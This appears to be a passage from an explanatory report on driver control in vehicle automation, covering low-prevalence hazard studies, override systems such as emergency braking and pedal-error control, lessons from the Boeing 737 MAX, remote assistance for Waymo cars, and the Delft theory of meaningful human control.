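Experiments on rare hazards give some idea of how fast the missed share might rise. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) reanalysed data from licensed drivers who had watched third-of-a-second dashboard-camera clips and said whether they saw a hazard that needed an immediate response. In the earlier analysis, drivers missed about twice as large a share of the hazards when hazards were rare. Song and Wolfe found a similar increase when hazards appeared in 4 per cent of clips instead of 50 per cent, even for the quarter of hazards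 that other drivers had rated most dangerous. However, in four of the five experiments the increase for that quarter was too small to rule out chance.

This supports the critics' view that people miss a larger share of hazards as hazards become rarer, but not their view of how large the effect is. Hazards became twelve and a half times rarer and the missed share roughly doubled, so the number of missed hazards would still fall to about a sixth of what it was. In the table, the missed share has to rise a hundredfold to cancel the improvement.

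The rise is probably steeper on the road. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that the effect tends to be larger when hazards are rarer still. A failure once a year is far rarer than a hazard in 4 per cent of clips. The participants were also shown every clip and knew to look for hazards. They had not spent months in a car that drove itself safely to work, and they had no reason to look at a phone instead.

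### The reply that manual drivers are inattentive too

Defenders of Level 2 systems can answer that people also daydream, read messages and fall asleep in cars with no automation. In a Level 2 car, the software may still catch what the driver misses, as in the two-agent argument.

Another made-up example shows why the reply has force. Suppose a stretch of driving contains 1,000 hazards and a manual driver misses 1 per cent of them, causing ten crashes. With the software on, the driver is less attentive and misses 10 per cent of the hazards the software leaves to them. But the software deals with all but 20, and the driver misses only two of those. Crashes fall from ten to two even though supervision has become much worse.

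This leaves out the hazards that software creates. A manual driver on an empty, straight road faces no danger from a worn lane marking, but lane-centring software may follow it towards the barrier. If the software adds 100 such hazards and the driver misses 10 per cent of them, there are ten more crashes, for a total of twelve, compared with ten for the manual driver. With 50 added hazards, the total is seven, and the Level 2 car is once again the safer of the two.

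To answer the reply, critics have to show not only that drivers supervise poorly, but also that the crashes caused by the software's errors and the driver's extra inattention outnumber those the software prevents. The fair comparison is with a manually driven car that has automatic emergency braking, since that car can also brake when its driver misses a lorry. ETSC told the European Commission in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) that research had found no convincing evidence of benefits beyond those of mandatory crash-avoidance technology. That weakens the defenders' claim that Level 2 saves lives, but it is not evidence of harm, and only crash records can settle the question.

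The critics' claim about control does not depend on the crash count, because drivers who cannot correct a failure have no effective control over it. But the phrase "only in name" overstates their case. In the table's second row, drivers still correct 95 failures out of 100, and many real failures unfold slowly enough for a moderately attentive person to catch them. The critics' argument is strongest for sudden, silent failures. Bainbridge considered failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, and concluded that only a reliable automatic response would be adequate. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant.

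## The view that software should sometimes overrule the driver or replace them

Bainbridge argued for automatic responses to sudden failures in machinery, but drivers can fail suddenly too. They fall asleep, misjudge a bend or press the accelerator when they mean to brake. Many engineers conclude that software should correct drivers at such moments, and some companies go further and build cars without drivers.

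Most new cars already have some form of **system override**, in which software adds to, limits or replaces the driver's input. This reverses the usual question about control, because the driver may be the one who is wrong.

### When the driver is the hazard

Supporters of this view often quote the 94 per cent figure that Santokh Singh reported in 2015 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Investigators studied a sample of crashes from 2005 to 2007 and assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94 per cent of them. But the critical reason is only the last event in the chain that leads to a crash, and Singh warned against reading it as the cause. If a driver brakes too late on an unlit road, the crash counts towards the 94 per cent even though a street lamp might have prevented it. The figure also does not show that software would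 have done better than the drivers.

The case is more convincing for particular errors. The attentive driver in the earlier drifting-car example took 1.3 seconds to react, and the car covered 39 metres in that time. Software that has already detected an obstacle can start braking in a fraction of a second. It can also brake when the driver is asleep.

### How the software changes the driver's input

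*Electronic stability control* compares how far the driver has turned the steering wheel with how fast the car is rotating. If the car rotates too little, it is sliding wide of the bend, and the software brakes the inside rear wheel to pull it in. If the car rotates too much, its tail is sliding out, and the software brakes the outside front wheel to straighten it. The software may also cut engine power while the driver is pressing the accelerator. Because it overrules the pedals to carry out the steering, drivers seldom feel that they have lost any control. Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, compared versions of the same models with and without the system and estimated in 2010 that it cut the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half.

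Automatic emergency braking calculates the time left before a collision by dividing the distance to whatever is ahead by the closing speed. When that time gets too short, the car warns the driver and then brakes. If the driver is braking too gently, many systems add the missing force.

*Emergency lane keeping* uses a camera to estimate when the car will cross the edge of its lane. If the driver has not signalled, the software steers the car back or brakes the wheels on one side. *Intelligent speed assistance* reads the limit from road signs or a digital map. Depending on the car, it sounds a warning, pushes the accelerator pedal back against the driver's foot or reduces engine power.

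*Pedal-error control* is software that limits engine power, and may apply the brakes, when a driver floors the accelerator with an obstacle right in front of the car.

| System | How the driver can override it |
|---|---|
| Stability control | Not by steering or pedals while it acts, though many cars have a switch to weaken it or turn it off beforehand |
| Emergency braking | In Europe, by an action such as flooring the accelerator |
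| Emergency lane keeping | By steering against it, or by signalling first |
| Speed assistance | By pressing the accelerator further, or switching it off |
| Pedal-error control | Varies by car, often through signs that the driver means to accelerate |

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new cars to have emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance, and to let the driver override each of them. All three come back on whenever the driver restarts the car. The software may therefore act against the driver's input, but only until the driver overrides it.

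According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022), the car industry's representative told a UN working party that regulators had discussed letting software override the driver in complex automation, but had so far not accepted it for simpler systems such as emergency braking.

### What emergency braking achieves

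Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared police-reported crashes in 22 American states between 2010 and 2014. Cars with a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the back of another vehicle about half as often as the same models without them. People who pay extra for safety equipment may be more careful drivers, which could explain part of the difference. But a much larger study in 2025, by a partnership between carmakers and the US government, found similar reductions of 46 per cent for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for those from 2021 to 2023.

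The systems protect pedestrians less well. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found about 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes among cars with pedestrian detection, but no sign of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting, on roads with limits of 50 miles per hour or more, or when the car was turning. IIHS president David Harkey told Carrier Management (2024) that this was why the institute had asked for a rule that covered night-time performance.

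Software can also brake when there is no obstacle. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that American lorry drivers have complained of braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by a guardrail on a bend. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner lorries since 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the lorries stopped completely in a traffic lane. The rate of false braking can't be calculated from these complaints, because nobody knows how many cases drivers never reported or how far the lorries had travelled. Lorries also handle differently from cars. Still, a vehicle that stops without reason on a motorway endangers the driver behind, who cannot override its braking.

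The risk of false braking is central to a dispute over the American rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph, brake for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and detect pedestrians in the dark.

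The speed matters. Suppose a car can brake at 7.8 metres per second squared, and its driver can avoid a stationary car by moving two metres sideways, accelerating at 5 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 100 km/h | 49 m | 25 m |

At 30 kilometres per hour, the software can wait to brake until it is too late to swerve, so it doesn't override a driver who could still steer round the obstacle. At 100 kilometres per hour, it has to start braking 49 metres from the obstacle, when the driver could still steer round it and may be about to do so. The higher the speed from which the car must be able to stop by itself, the earlier the software has to override a driver who may have the situation under control.

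The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, says the rule would make cars brake unpredictably. It sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month. The rule includes tests for false braking, but only for driving over a steel plate in the road and passing between two parked cars.

When NHTSA adopted its automatic emergency braking rule, the agency's deputy head called the technology "mature enough to require". On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars struggled at high speeds and in low light, while safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. Several headlines said the deadline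 had already changed, but the 2029 date remains in force until NHTSA issues a final rule.

Cars that already have emergency braking would keep it if the stricter standard were delayed. By the end of 2023, 20 manufacturers had fitted it to at least 95 per cent of their vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The dispute is over how well the systems must work. NHTSA had estimated that the stricter standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million.

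### Pressing the wrong pedal

Emergency braking often cannot help a driver who has pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. If flooring the accelerator cancels the braking, it does so even when the driver floors it by mistake, because the software receives the same signal either way. In 2012, after floor mats had trapped accelerator pedals, NHTSA proposed that the brake pedal override the accelerator whenever a driver pressed both. That does not help a driver who has confused the pedals, because they press only the accelerator.

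Japan asked the UN for a separate rule because its population is ageing. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* reports that older drivers there are eight times as likely as others to press the wrong pedal. It also cites British data in which seven out of eight such crashes involved cars with automatic transmissions.

UN Regulation 175 took effect on 23 June 2025, and the United Nations lists 59 parties to it. Countries that join do not have to make the equipment compulsory. In the test, the car stands 1 metre or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. The car must either not hit the obstacle, or hit it at no more than 8 kilometres per hour and at least 30 per cent more slowly than it would have without the system.

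The two limits catch different cars. A powerful car that accelerates at 5 metres per second squared would cover 1.5 metres and hit the obstacle at

√(2 × 5 × 1.5) = 3.9 metres per second, or about 14 kilometres per hour.

Cutting this speed by 30 per cent would leave nearly 10 kilometres per hour, so the absolute limit of 8 is the stricter requirement. A car that accelerates more slowly, at 3 metres per second squared, would arrive at just under 11 kilometres per hour. A 30 per cent cut would bring that below 8, so the percentage requirement is stricter for this car.

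An amended version also covers light goods vehicles and cars that are already creeping forward, as an automatic does when the driver lifts off the brake. In the creeping test, a car can hit the obstacle and still pass if it has begun to hold back its acceleration by the moment of impact. Japan will apply the amended version to new models from September 2030, according to the transport ministry's summary, *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要*. The original version becomes compulsory there in 2028, and Asia Business Daily reports that South Korea will require similar devices in new cars from 2029.

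Evidence that the devices prevent crashes comes largely from manufacturers. Toyota studied about 2,500 car-park accidents involving three of its models in 2015 and 2016, and reported roughly 70 per cent fewer pedal-error crashes in cars with its obstacle-sensing brakes. But Toyota was evaluating its own product, and a count of crashes does not measure how often the software held back a driver who meant to accelerate. France's representative asked about such false positives when the UN talks began.

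To avoid overruling a driver who means to accelerate hard, designers look for signs of intent. Japan Today's *All cars in Japan to have systems preventing accidents* describes software that allows strong acceleration if the driver has recently braked, is going uphill or has used a turn signal. These signs are imperfect, since a driver can signal, turn into a parking space and then press the wrong pedal.

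The regulation also covers only a small part of the problem. In July 2024 a driver in Seoul sped out of a hotel car park and down a city street, killing nine people. A court later found that he had mistaken the accelerator for the brake. A device that works only when the car is stationary or creeping and an obstacle is within a metre and a half would not have intervened for most of that journey.

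### Hard and soft limits

Aircraft designers have argued about the same problem for decades. In *Driving automation: learning from aviation about design philosophies* (2007), Mark Young, Neville Stanton and Don Harris distinguish between **hard** automation, which gives the computer ultimate authority and prevents the operator from exceeding the limits it sets, and **soft** automation, which lets the operator exceed them.

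Airbus is the usual example of the hard approach. In normal operation, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets as much lift as the aircraft can safely produce, and the computer prevents a stall. The pilot can therefore react to a mountain ahead without worrying about pulling too hard. On the Boeing 777, the controls get heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

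Supporters of soft limits can point to a China Airlines flight in 1985. A Boeing 747 fell some 30,000 feet out of control, and the crew recovered only by putting far more load on the airframe than its designers had allowed for. The aircraft was badly damaged, but everyone on board survived. A hard limit that protected the wings might also have stopped the crew from recovering.

Young, Stanton and Harris considered which approach suits cars and explored a third, in which the driver and the software cooperate and neither simply commands the other. Their comparison of aircraft with cars needs some care. Pilots train regularly for emergencies and most drivers never do, which weakens the case for trusting drivers to exceed a limit wisely. But regulators examine aircraft software and sensors far more closely than those in cars, which also weakens the case for hard limits.

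The Boeing 737 MAX shows that an override can exist and still fail. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed close to a stall. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 that sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The software pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it again with switches on the control column. About five seconds after he let go, the software pushed it down again. He countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column would have stopped such automatic movements, but Boeing had removed that protection for MCAS and left the software out of the pilots' manuals.

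Pilots could disable MCAS with a pair of cut-out switches. Boeing told airlines about the switches after the first crash, and the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight used them in March 2019. But the switches also cut power to the motor that could have raised the nose, and the plane was flying too fast for the crew to move the tail by hand against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

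MCAS had no hard limit like those on Airbus aircraft, and in principle the pilots could override it at any time. In practice they lost control because they had too little time to work out what was happening, find the right switches and physically move the tail. The redesigned software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the aircraft seems close to a stall, and can never push the nose down more than a pilot can counteract by pulling back on the control column. Carmakers could adopt each of these rules. Emergency braking that a single faulty sensor can trigger repeatedly would have the same weakness as the original MCAS.

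### Should a car refuse full acceleration on a residential street?

A driver might floor the accelerator of an electric car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour between rows of parked cars. If the car accelerated at 5 metres per second squared, it would reach 66 kilometres per hour in two seconds. If the software limited acceleration to 1.5 metres per second squared, the car would reach 41 kilometres per hour in the same time and would have less than half as much kinetic energy if it hit something.

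Supporters of a limit can say that hardly anyone needs to exceed it. The driver keeps the steering, the brakes and enough power for ordinary driving. The limit mostly protects people outside the car, such as a child on the pavement, who never agreed to rely on the driver's judgement or accuracy.

Opponents can argue that the rare exceptions matter a great deal. A driver may need to get off a level crossing, or out of the way of a lorry that is sliding towards the car from behind. The software may have the wrong location for the car. If it places the car on a residential street when it is actually on the motorway slip road alongside, the car will join fast traffic too slowly. If another vehicle then hits it, the manufacturer's refusal to let the driver overrule the software will have helped to cause the crash.

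How well a soft limit works as a compromise depends largely on how the driver overrides it. Pressing the accelerator harder is a poor signal, because drivers who have mistaken it for the brake also press harder when the car fails to slow down. An action that a panicking person is unlikely to perform, such as releasing the pedal completely and pressing it twice, would better distinguish deliberate acceleration from pedal confusion. It would delay the driver on the level crossing by perhaps a second, which may be too long, and owners would have to know about it in advance.

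A soft limit, which the driver can override, prevents mistakes nearly as well as a hard limit and has few drawbacks. But it will not stop someone who wants to race, since that driver can quickly learn to override it. Preventing deliberate misuse takes a hard limit, which is easiest to justify for drivers who have already shown that they are dangerous. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that lets courts order speed limiters for some people convicted of reckless driving.

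### Cars without a driver

After a small trial, Google went further and stopped developing a system that would hand control back to a driver. In 2012 its self-driving project, now the company Waymo, let employees from other departments use prototype cars on the motorway. They promised to watch the road and knew that cameras were filming them, but one turned round at 65 miles per hour to look for a laptop on the back seat. John Krafcik, later Waymo's chief executive, said that others had napped or put on make-up. The trial was informal and had no control group, but the volunteers had good reason to behave well, so ordinary owners would probably have done no better. In 2014 Google presented a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals.

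Tesla designed its Cybercab on the same principle. Elon Musk unveiled the two-seater, which had no steering wheel or pedals, in October 2024 and said that private individuals would be able to buy one.

American brake rules were written for cars with drivers and require a foot pedal. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping this requirement for automated cars that have no manual controls. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a pedal within a passenger's reach could be dangerous, since someone might press it by accident or to interfere with the car. The required stopping distances would stay the same. The braking system would have to be on board, so a manufacturer could not build a car that brakes only on outside commands.

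A passenger in such a car has neither nominal nor effective control, so there is no gap between the two, and nobody can blame the passenger for failing to take over. But in Koopman and Osyk's formula, the share of failures that nobody on board corrects is now 100 per cent. The software has to be good enough without help from anyone on board, as in the last row of the earlier table.

### The people who answer the car's questions

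Companies that operate driverless cars still employ people to help the cars. In **remote assistance**, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the software keeps driving. This differs from remote driving, in which a person steers the car over a data link.

A case in Austin, Texas, shows what can go wrong. Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, sets out the sequence:

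1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, ahead of any other vehicle.
2. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals.
4. A fourth human driver passed the bus.
5. The assistant answered "No".
6. The car drove past while the stop arms were still out, and another human driver followed it.

Nobody was hurt. The software acted correctly until a person advised it otherwise, which fits the argument that human input is often the hazard. The case also shows that removing the driver did not remove human error, because the assistant's mistake could still change what the car did. The car was stationary, so the assistant could have taken longer to look than a driver can in an emergency. The preliminary report does not explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

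One remedy would be for the car to weigh the remote assistant's answer against its own sensor data. If its cameras suggest a school bus with its lights flashing, a single "No" from the assistant need not be enough to send the car forward. The car could ask a second assistant, which would take a few seconds, because a wrong answer could kill a child.

The Austin schools had reported similar incidents before. The January case happened after Waymo told NHTSA in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. Koopman says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem. The NTSB later began investigating another illegal pass on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

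There can also be too few remote staff. One assistant can serve many cars as long as they rarely need help, but a city-wide fault makes them all need it at the same time. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

Remote assistants play no part in sudden emergencies. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, was travelling at 17 miles per hour under the software's sole control when it braked and hit a pupil on foot, who reported minor injuries. NTSB investigators found that an assistant called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

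Passengers have even less control. In a Waymo, they can call support staff or ask the car to pull over, but the car's software determines where it stops, and a passenger who sees it start to pass a school bus cannot brake. A button that stopped the car at once would give passengers some effective control then, but it would also let a frightened or drunk passenger stop the car in the fast lane of a motorway.

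## The view that control depends on reasons and responsibility

A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot steer or brake, but other people designed the taxi, approved it and sent it onto the road. A group of philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands argues that these people can control a car without touching it. The group also argues that a driver with both hands on the wheel may lack the kind of control that would make it fair to blame them for a crash.

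Proponents of this view use the term **meaningful human control**, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) recounts that scientists, entrepreneurs and campaigners called in 2015 for a ban on offensive weapons that lacked such control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea into a theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) brings together the work of a four-year project that applied the theory to cars.

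The theory is meant to prevent **responsibility gaps**, in which someone gets hurt and it is unclear who should have prevented it or who should answer for it. One kind of gap arises after a crash, when nobody can fairly be blamed. Another arises before a crash, when the people who ought to prevent harm don't know that this is their job or can't do it.

### Tracking and tracing

**Tracking** means that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and changes when those reasons change. "Reasons" covers intentions, plans and moral considerations, such as wanting to get home or not wanting to injure a cyclist.

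**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do, and knows that they may be morally answerable for what it does. This person must also be physically and mentally capable of doing their part in controlling it.

Neither condition requires anyone to operate the machine directly. A lift, for example, is under meaningful human control even though nobody inside it operates the motor. When a passenger presses the button for the fourth floor, the lift responds to their reason for getting in, and also to the reason the building code requires it to stay still while the doors are open. The passenger doesn't know how the motor works, but a maintenance engineer knows the lift's limits and answers for its condition.

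The Delft theory's idea of control differs from the Vienna Convention's, which requires a driver who can act on the vehicle directly. It also differs from effective control, which concerns one person and the few seconds before a crash. The Delft theory covers everyone who shaped the car's behaviour, including people who made their decisions years earlier.

### Whose reasons the car should follow

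These people often want different things. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged such people's reasons on a scale by how close they are to the car's behaviour. A **proximal** reason is specific and immediate, such as a driver's wish to pass the cyclist ahead. A **distal** reason is more general and further away in time and space, such as a city's aim of reducing cycling injuries.

A driver can have reasons at several points on the scale during one journey. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) distinguish moral reasons such as respecting the rules, strategic ones such as going home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. A car that does not overtake a cyclist on a narrow road when the driver wants to fails to track the driver's tactical reason, but it may track a moral reason the driver also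 has.

The European dispute over Tesla's speed offset is partly about whose reasons count. A setting that lets the car exceed the limit by 10 per cent tracks a hurried driver's reasons more closely, but tracks those of the authority that set the limit less closely. The theory does not determine whose reasons should take priority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left open which people and reasons are relevant, and the Delft group regards this as a question for society that nobody can settle permanently. A manufacturer's claim that a car follows human reasons therefore means very little unless the manufacturer specifies whose reasons the car follows.

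Sometimes the car's behaviour does not track anyone's reasons. For example, lane-centring software may follow a worn marking towards a barrier, which the driver, the engineers and the road authority all want the car to avoid.

### A driver with a working brake

Suppose a woman rents a Level 2 car. She watches the road, her foot is near the brake, and the brake works. A lorry has stopped in her lane. She sees it in good time but believes the car will stop for it, because it has stopped for slower traffic all morning. However, this car's software often fails to respond to stationary vehicles at motorway speed. By the time she realises that the car is not slowing down, she is too close to stop.

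She had nominal control throughout and could physically have stopped the car until the last moments. But she fails the tracing condition because she didn't know what the software could not do. Another driver might know this but believe that the manufacturer is responsible for whatever the car does while the system is on, and would then fail the other half of the condition.

Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, estimated how many skills, rules and reasoning behaviours a newly licensed driver needs at each level of automation. Between manual driving and Level 2, the software takes over some routine work and the number of skills falls from 128 to 114, but the driver has more to understand and the number of reasoning behaviours rises from 65 to 81. The estimates rest partly on the researchers' own inferences, so the direction of these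 changes matters more than the exact numbers.

It is unclear who should teach drivers this. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure buyers understand their cars' assistance systems. Some examiners doubted that training would help. They thought supervising automation takes extensive practice and personal qualities that not everyone has.

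An engineer at the manufacturer might satisfy the tracing condition instead of the driver. She knows that the software misses stationary lorries, and she may accept that she is answerable for releasing it. But if her company's contract makes the driver responsible for everything, formal responsibility rests entirely with someone who lacks her knowledge. Calvert and colleagues describe such responsibility as nominal and say that it may be psychologically, physically or morally unreasonable in practice.

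Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report that 11 experts from industry, government and research reached a similar view at a workshop. They agreed that drivers often lack meaningful control at Levels 2 and 3 because they misunderstand their role, trust the system too much and sometimes don't know which mode the car is in. The experts also complained that regulators interpret vague rules differently. Their agreement is weak evidence, since the organisers chose the participants and opened the day with a presentation on why meaningful human control matters.

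### Scoring a car for tracing

To make tracing easier to assess, Simeon Calvert and others at Delft devised an **evaluation cascade**. Assessors score each person involved on a six-point scale, with a maximum of 5, for four things:

- whether anyone is exerting operational control over the vehicle
- how far a human is involved
- how well that person understands the system and can use it
- how well that person understands their moral responsibility for it

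For each item, the assessors keep the highest score that anyone achieves. They then work down the list and carry forward the lowest score so far, so a low score on one item limits every later result. In a published example, a car that either a person or software could drive scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, for a final score of 2 out of 5. Somebody or something was clearly operating the car, but the people involved understood too little about the system and their responsibility for it.

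Taking the highest score for each item has a drawback, as some invented scores for the rental car show.

| | Driver | Engineer | Highest score | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Human involvement | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding of the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding of responsibility | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The car scores 4 out of 5, although the driver doesn't understand the software and the engineer isn't there to brake. The method combines the driver's ability to brake with the engineer's knowledge. Assessors could avoid this by finding each person's lowest score and then taking the higher of the two. The driver's lowest score is 1 and the engineer's is 0, so the car would score 1. This approach is closer to the tracing condition, which requires a single person to understand both the system and their own responsibility.

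### Two ways to divide the steering

The theory also affects how engineers might design the controls. In **traded control**, the driver and the software take turns steering, and the automation switches off when the driver turns the wheel hard enough. In **haptic shared control**, both act on the wheel at once, and the driver feels the software's steering as a force in their hands. Haptic shared control resembles the cooperative approach that Young, Stanton and Harris explored as an alternative to hard and soft limits.

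Suppose the software wrongly steers left with 1.5 newton-metres of torque, and the driver steers right with 2.

- Under traded control, the software gives way. The driver's full 2 newton-metres turn the wheel to the right.
- Under haptic shared control, the two torques partly cancel and only 0.5 newton-metres remain. The driver has to keep pushing for as long as the software is wrong.

Traded control therefore makes a correction easier once the driver has started it. Haptic shared control may help the driver start sooner, because the driver can feel the software turning the wheel the wrong way before the car has moved far. It also keeps the driver physically involved when nothing is wrong.

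### The Delft simulator experiment

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, published in May 2026, compared the two designs. The researchers recruited 24 licensed drivers aged 23 to 36 from the university's students and staff. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove about 1.4 kilometres along a two-way country road, using a steering wheel that could push back.

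Participants had no pedals, and the simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour. The other traffic travelled at 40, so participants had to keep moving into the oncoming lane to overtake. After practising, each participant drove once manually and then eight times with automation, four times in each mode, in random order.

In every automated drive, the software failed once without alerting the participant. It followed a recorded path into a motorcycle, as if it had not detected the rider, and only the participant's steering could prevent a collision. The researchers had warned participants that the automation was still in development and that they would have to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

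In the traded mode, the automation gave up all authority when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton-metres. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, that takes a push of about one newton. Regulation 171 allows up to 50 newtons. Once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually took over again.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results vary from one drive to another.

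| Measure | Haptic shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter by 1.33 |
| Driver's peak torque | Lower by 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer by 0.35 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher by 1.37 |
| Conflict between the driver's and the software's steering | No detected difference |
| Steering reversals, smoothness, distance from the recorded path | No detected difference |

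Drivers using haptic shared control reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept a safer margin from the motorcycle. The researchers had also expected them to resist the software less, but found no evidence that they did.

Some of the advantage may come from how the researchers measured it. They counted the driver as responding when authority passed to the driver in the traded mode, but when the driver and the software first pushed against each other in the haptic mode. They also counted each new conflict in the haptic mode as a takeover, so the number of takeovers is not quite comparable between the modes. The longer time to collision is better evidence of a real benefit because it does not depend on these definitions, although the difference was small.

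### Feeling in control

After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". After allowing for the control mode and the other driving measures, the researchers found that slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of sufficient control, the opposite of what they had expected.

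This suggests that a driver's feeling of control can differ from their effective control. A driver who reacts late has less time to avoid the motorcycle, and therefore less effective control, but may feel more in control. The researchers suggest this is because reacting late requires a bigger correction, and a big movement feels more like control than a small one.

They also considered complacency, since drivers who feel in control may relax and react late. They thought their comparison of the two modes contradicted this, because drivers using haptic shared control both reacted faster and gave higher ratings for control. But complacency could still explain the differences between drives in the same mode.

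The finding could also be due to chance. The researchers tested 15 predicted links between driving and ratings. The p-value for this one was 0.014, so chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 1.4 per cent of the time. A strict correction for 15 tests would require a p-value below about 0.003 (0.05 ÷ 15).

Only one of the 15 predictions held up, and it would pass the stricter test. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. But the car was following a recorded path and never took the driver's intentions into account. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood by adjusting the forces in the steering wheel, without making the car track their reasons any better.

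Participants also rated haptic shared control higher for control, cooperation, safety and trust, though the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. Participants felt about equally responsible in both modes. In written comments, one said that letting go of the wheel in the traded mode made them feel less responsible, while another felt less responsible when the haptic steering forced the car into particular moves.

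The experiment tested only twenty-four young people from one university, who cannot represent drivers in general, and it used a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. The researchers deliberately used simple versions of both designs, without warnings or any adaptation to the driver, and say that the results may not apply to better ones. Participants could not brake, which is the first thing many drivers would do. They also met a failure in each of eight short drives, so the results are weak evidence of how drivers would react after months without one.

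### What Tesla drivers said

Suryana and colleagues looked at experienced users instead. They analysed interviews with 99 drivers who had used a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. A program searched the transcripts for places where drivers mentioned a driving task within about 20 words of a term such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Adding up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane gives these totals:

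| What the driver reported | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Did not trust it | 1 | 9 |

Drivers who felt unsafe always described a car that was not doing what they wanted. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the same few sentences were often the source for both the feeling and the car's failure. For example, a driver who complains that the car brakes wildly is reporting both a failure of tracking and a feeling of danger.

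In 13 cases, drivers felt safe anyway. One driver nearly always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking, and said this made them feel very safe. Another braked manually when the car slowed too late for a stop sign, but had never felt unsafe. Both relied on being able to override the car, but it is unclear from the interviews whether they would have managed to in a sudden emergency. In other cases, drivers felt safe because they thought the car drove better than they did. One had seen the car choose the faster lane so often that they no longer thought it was a coincidence.

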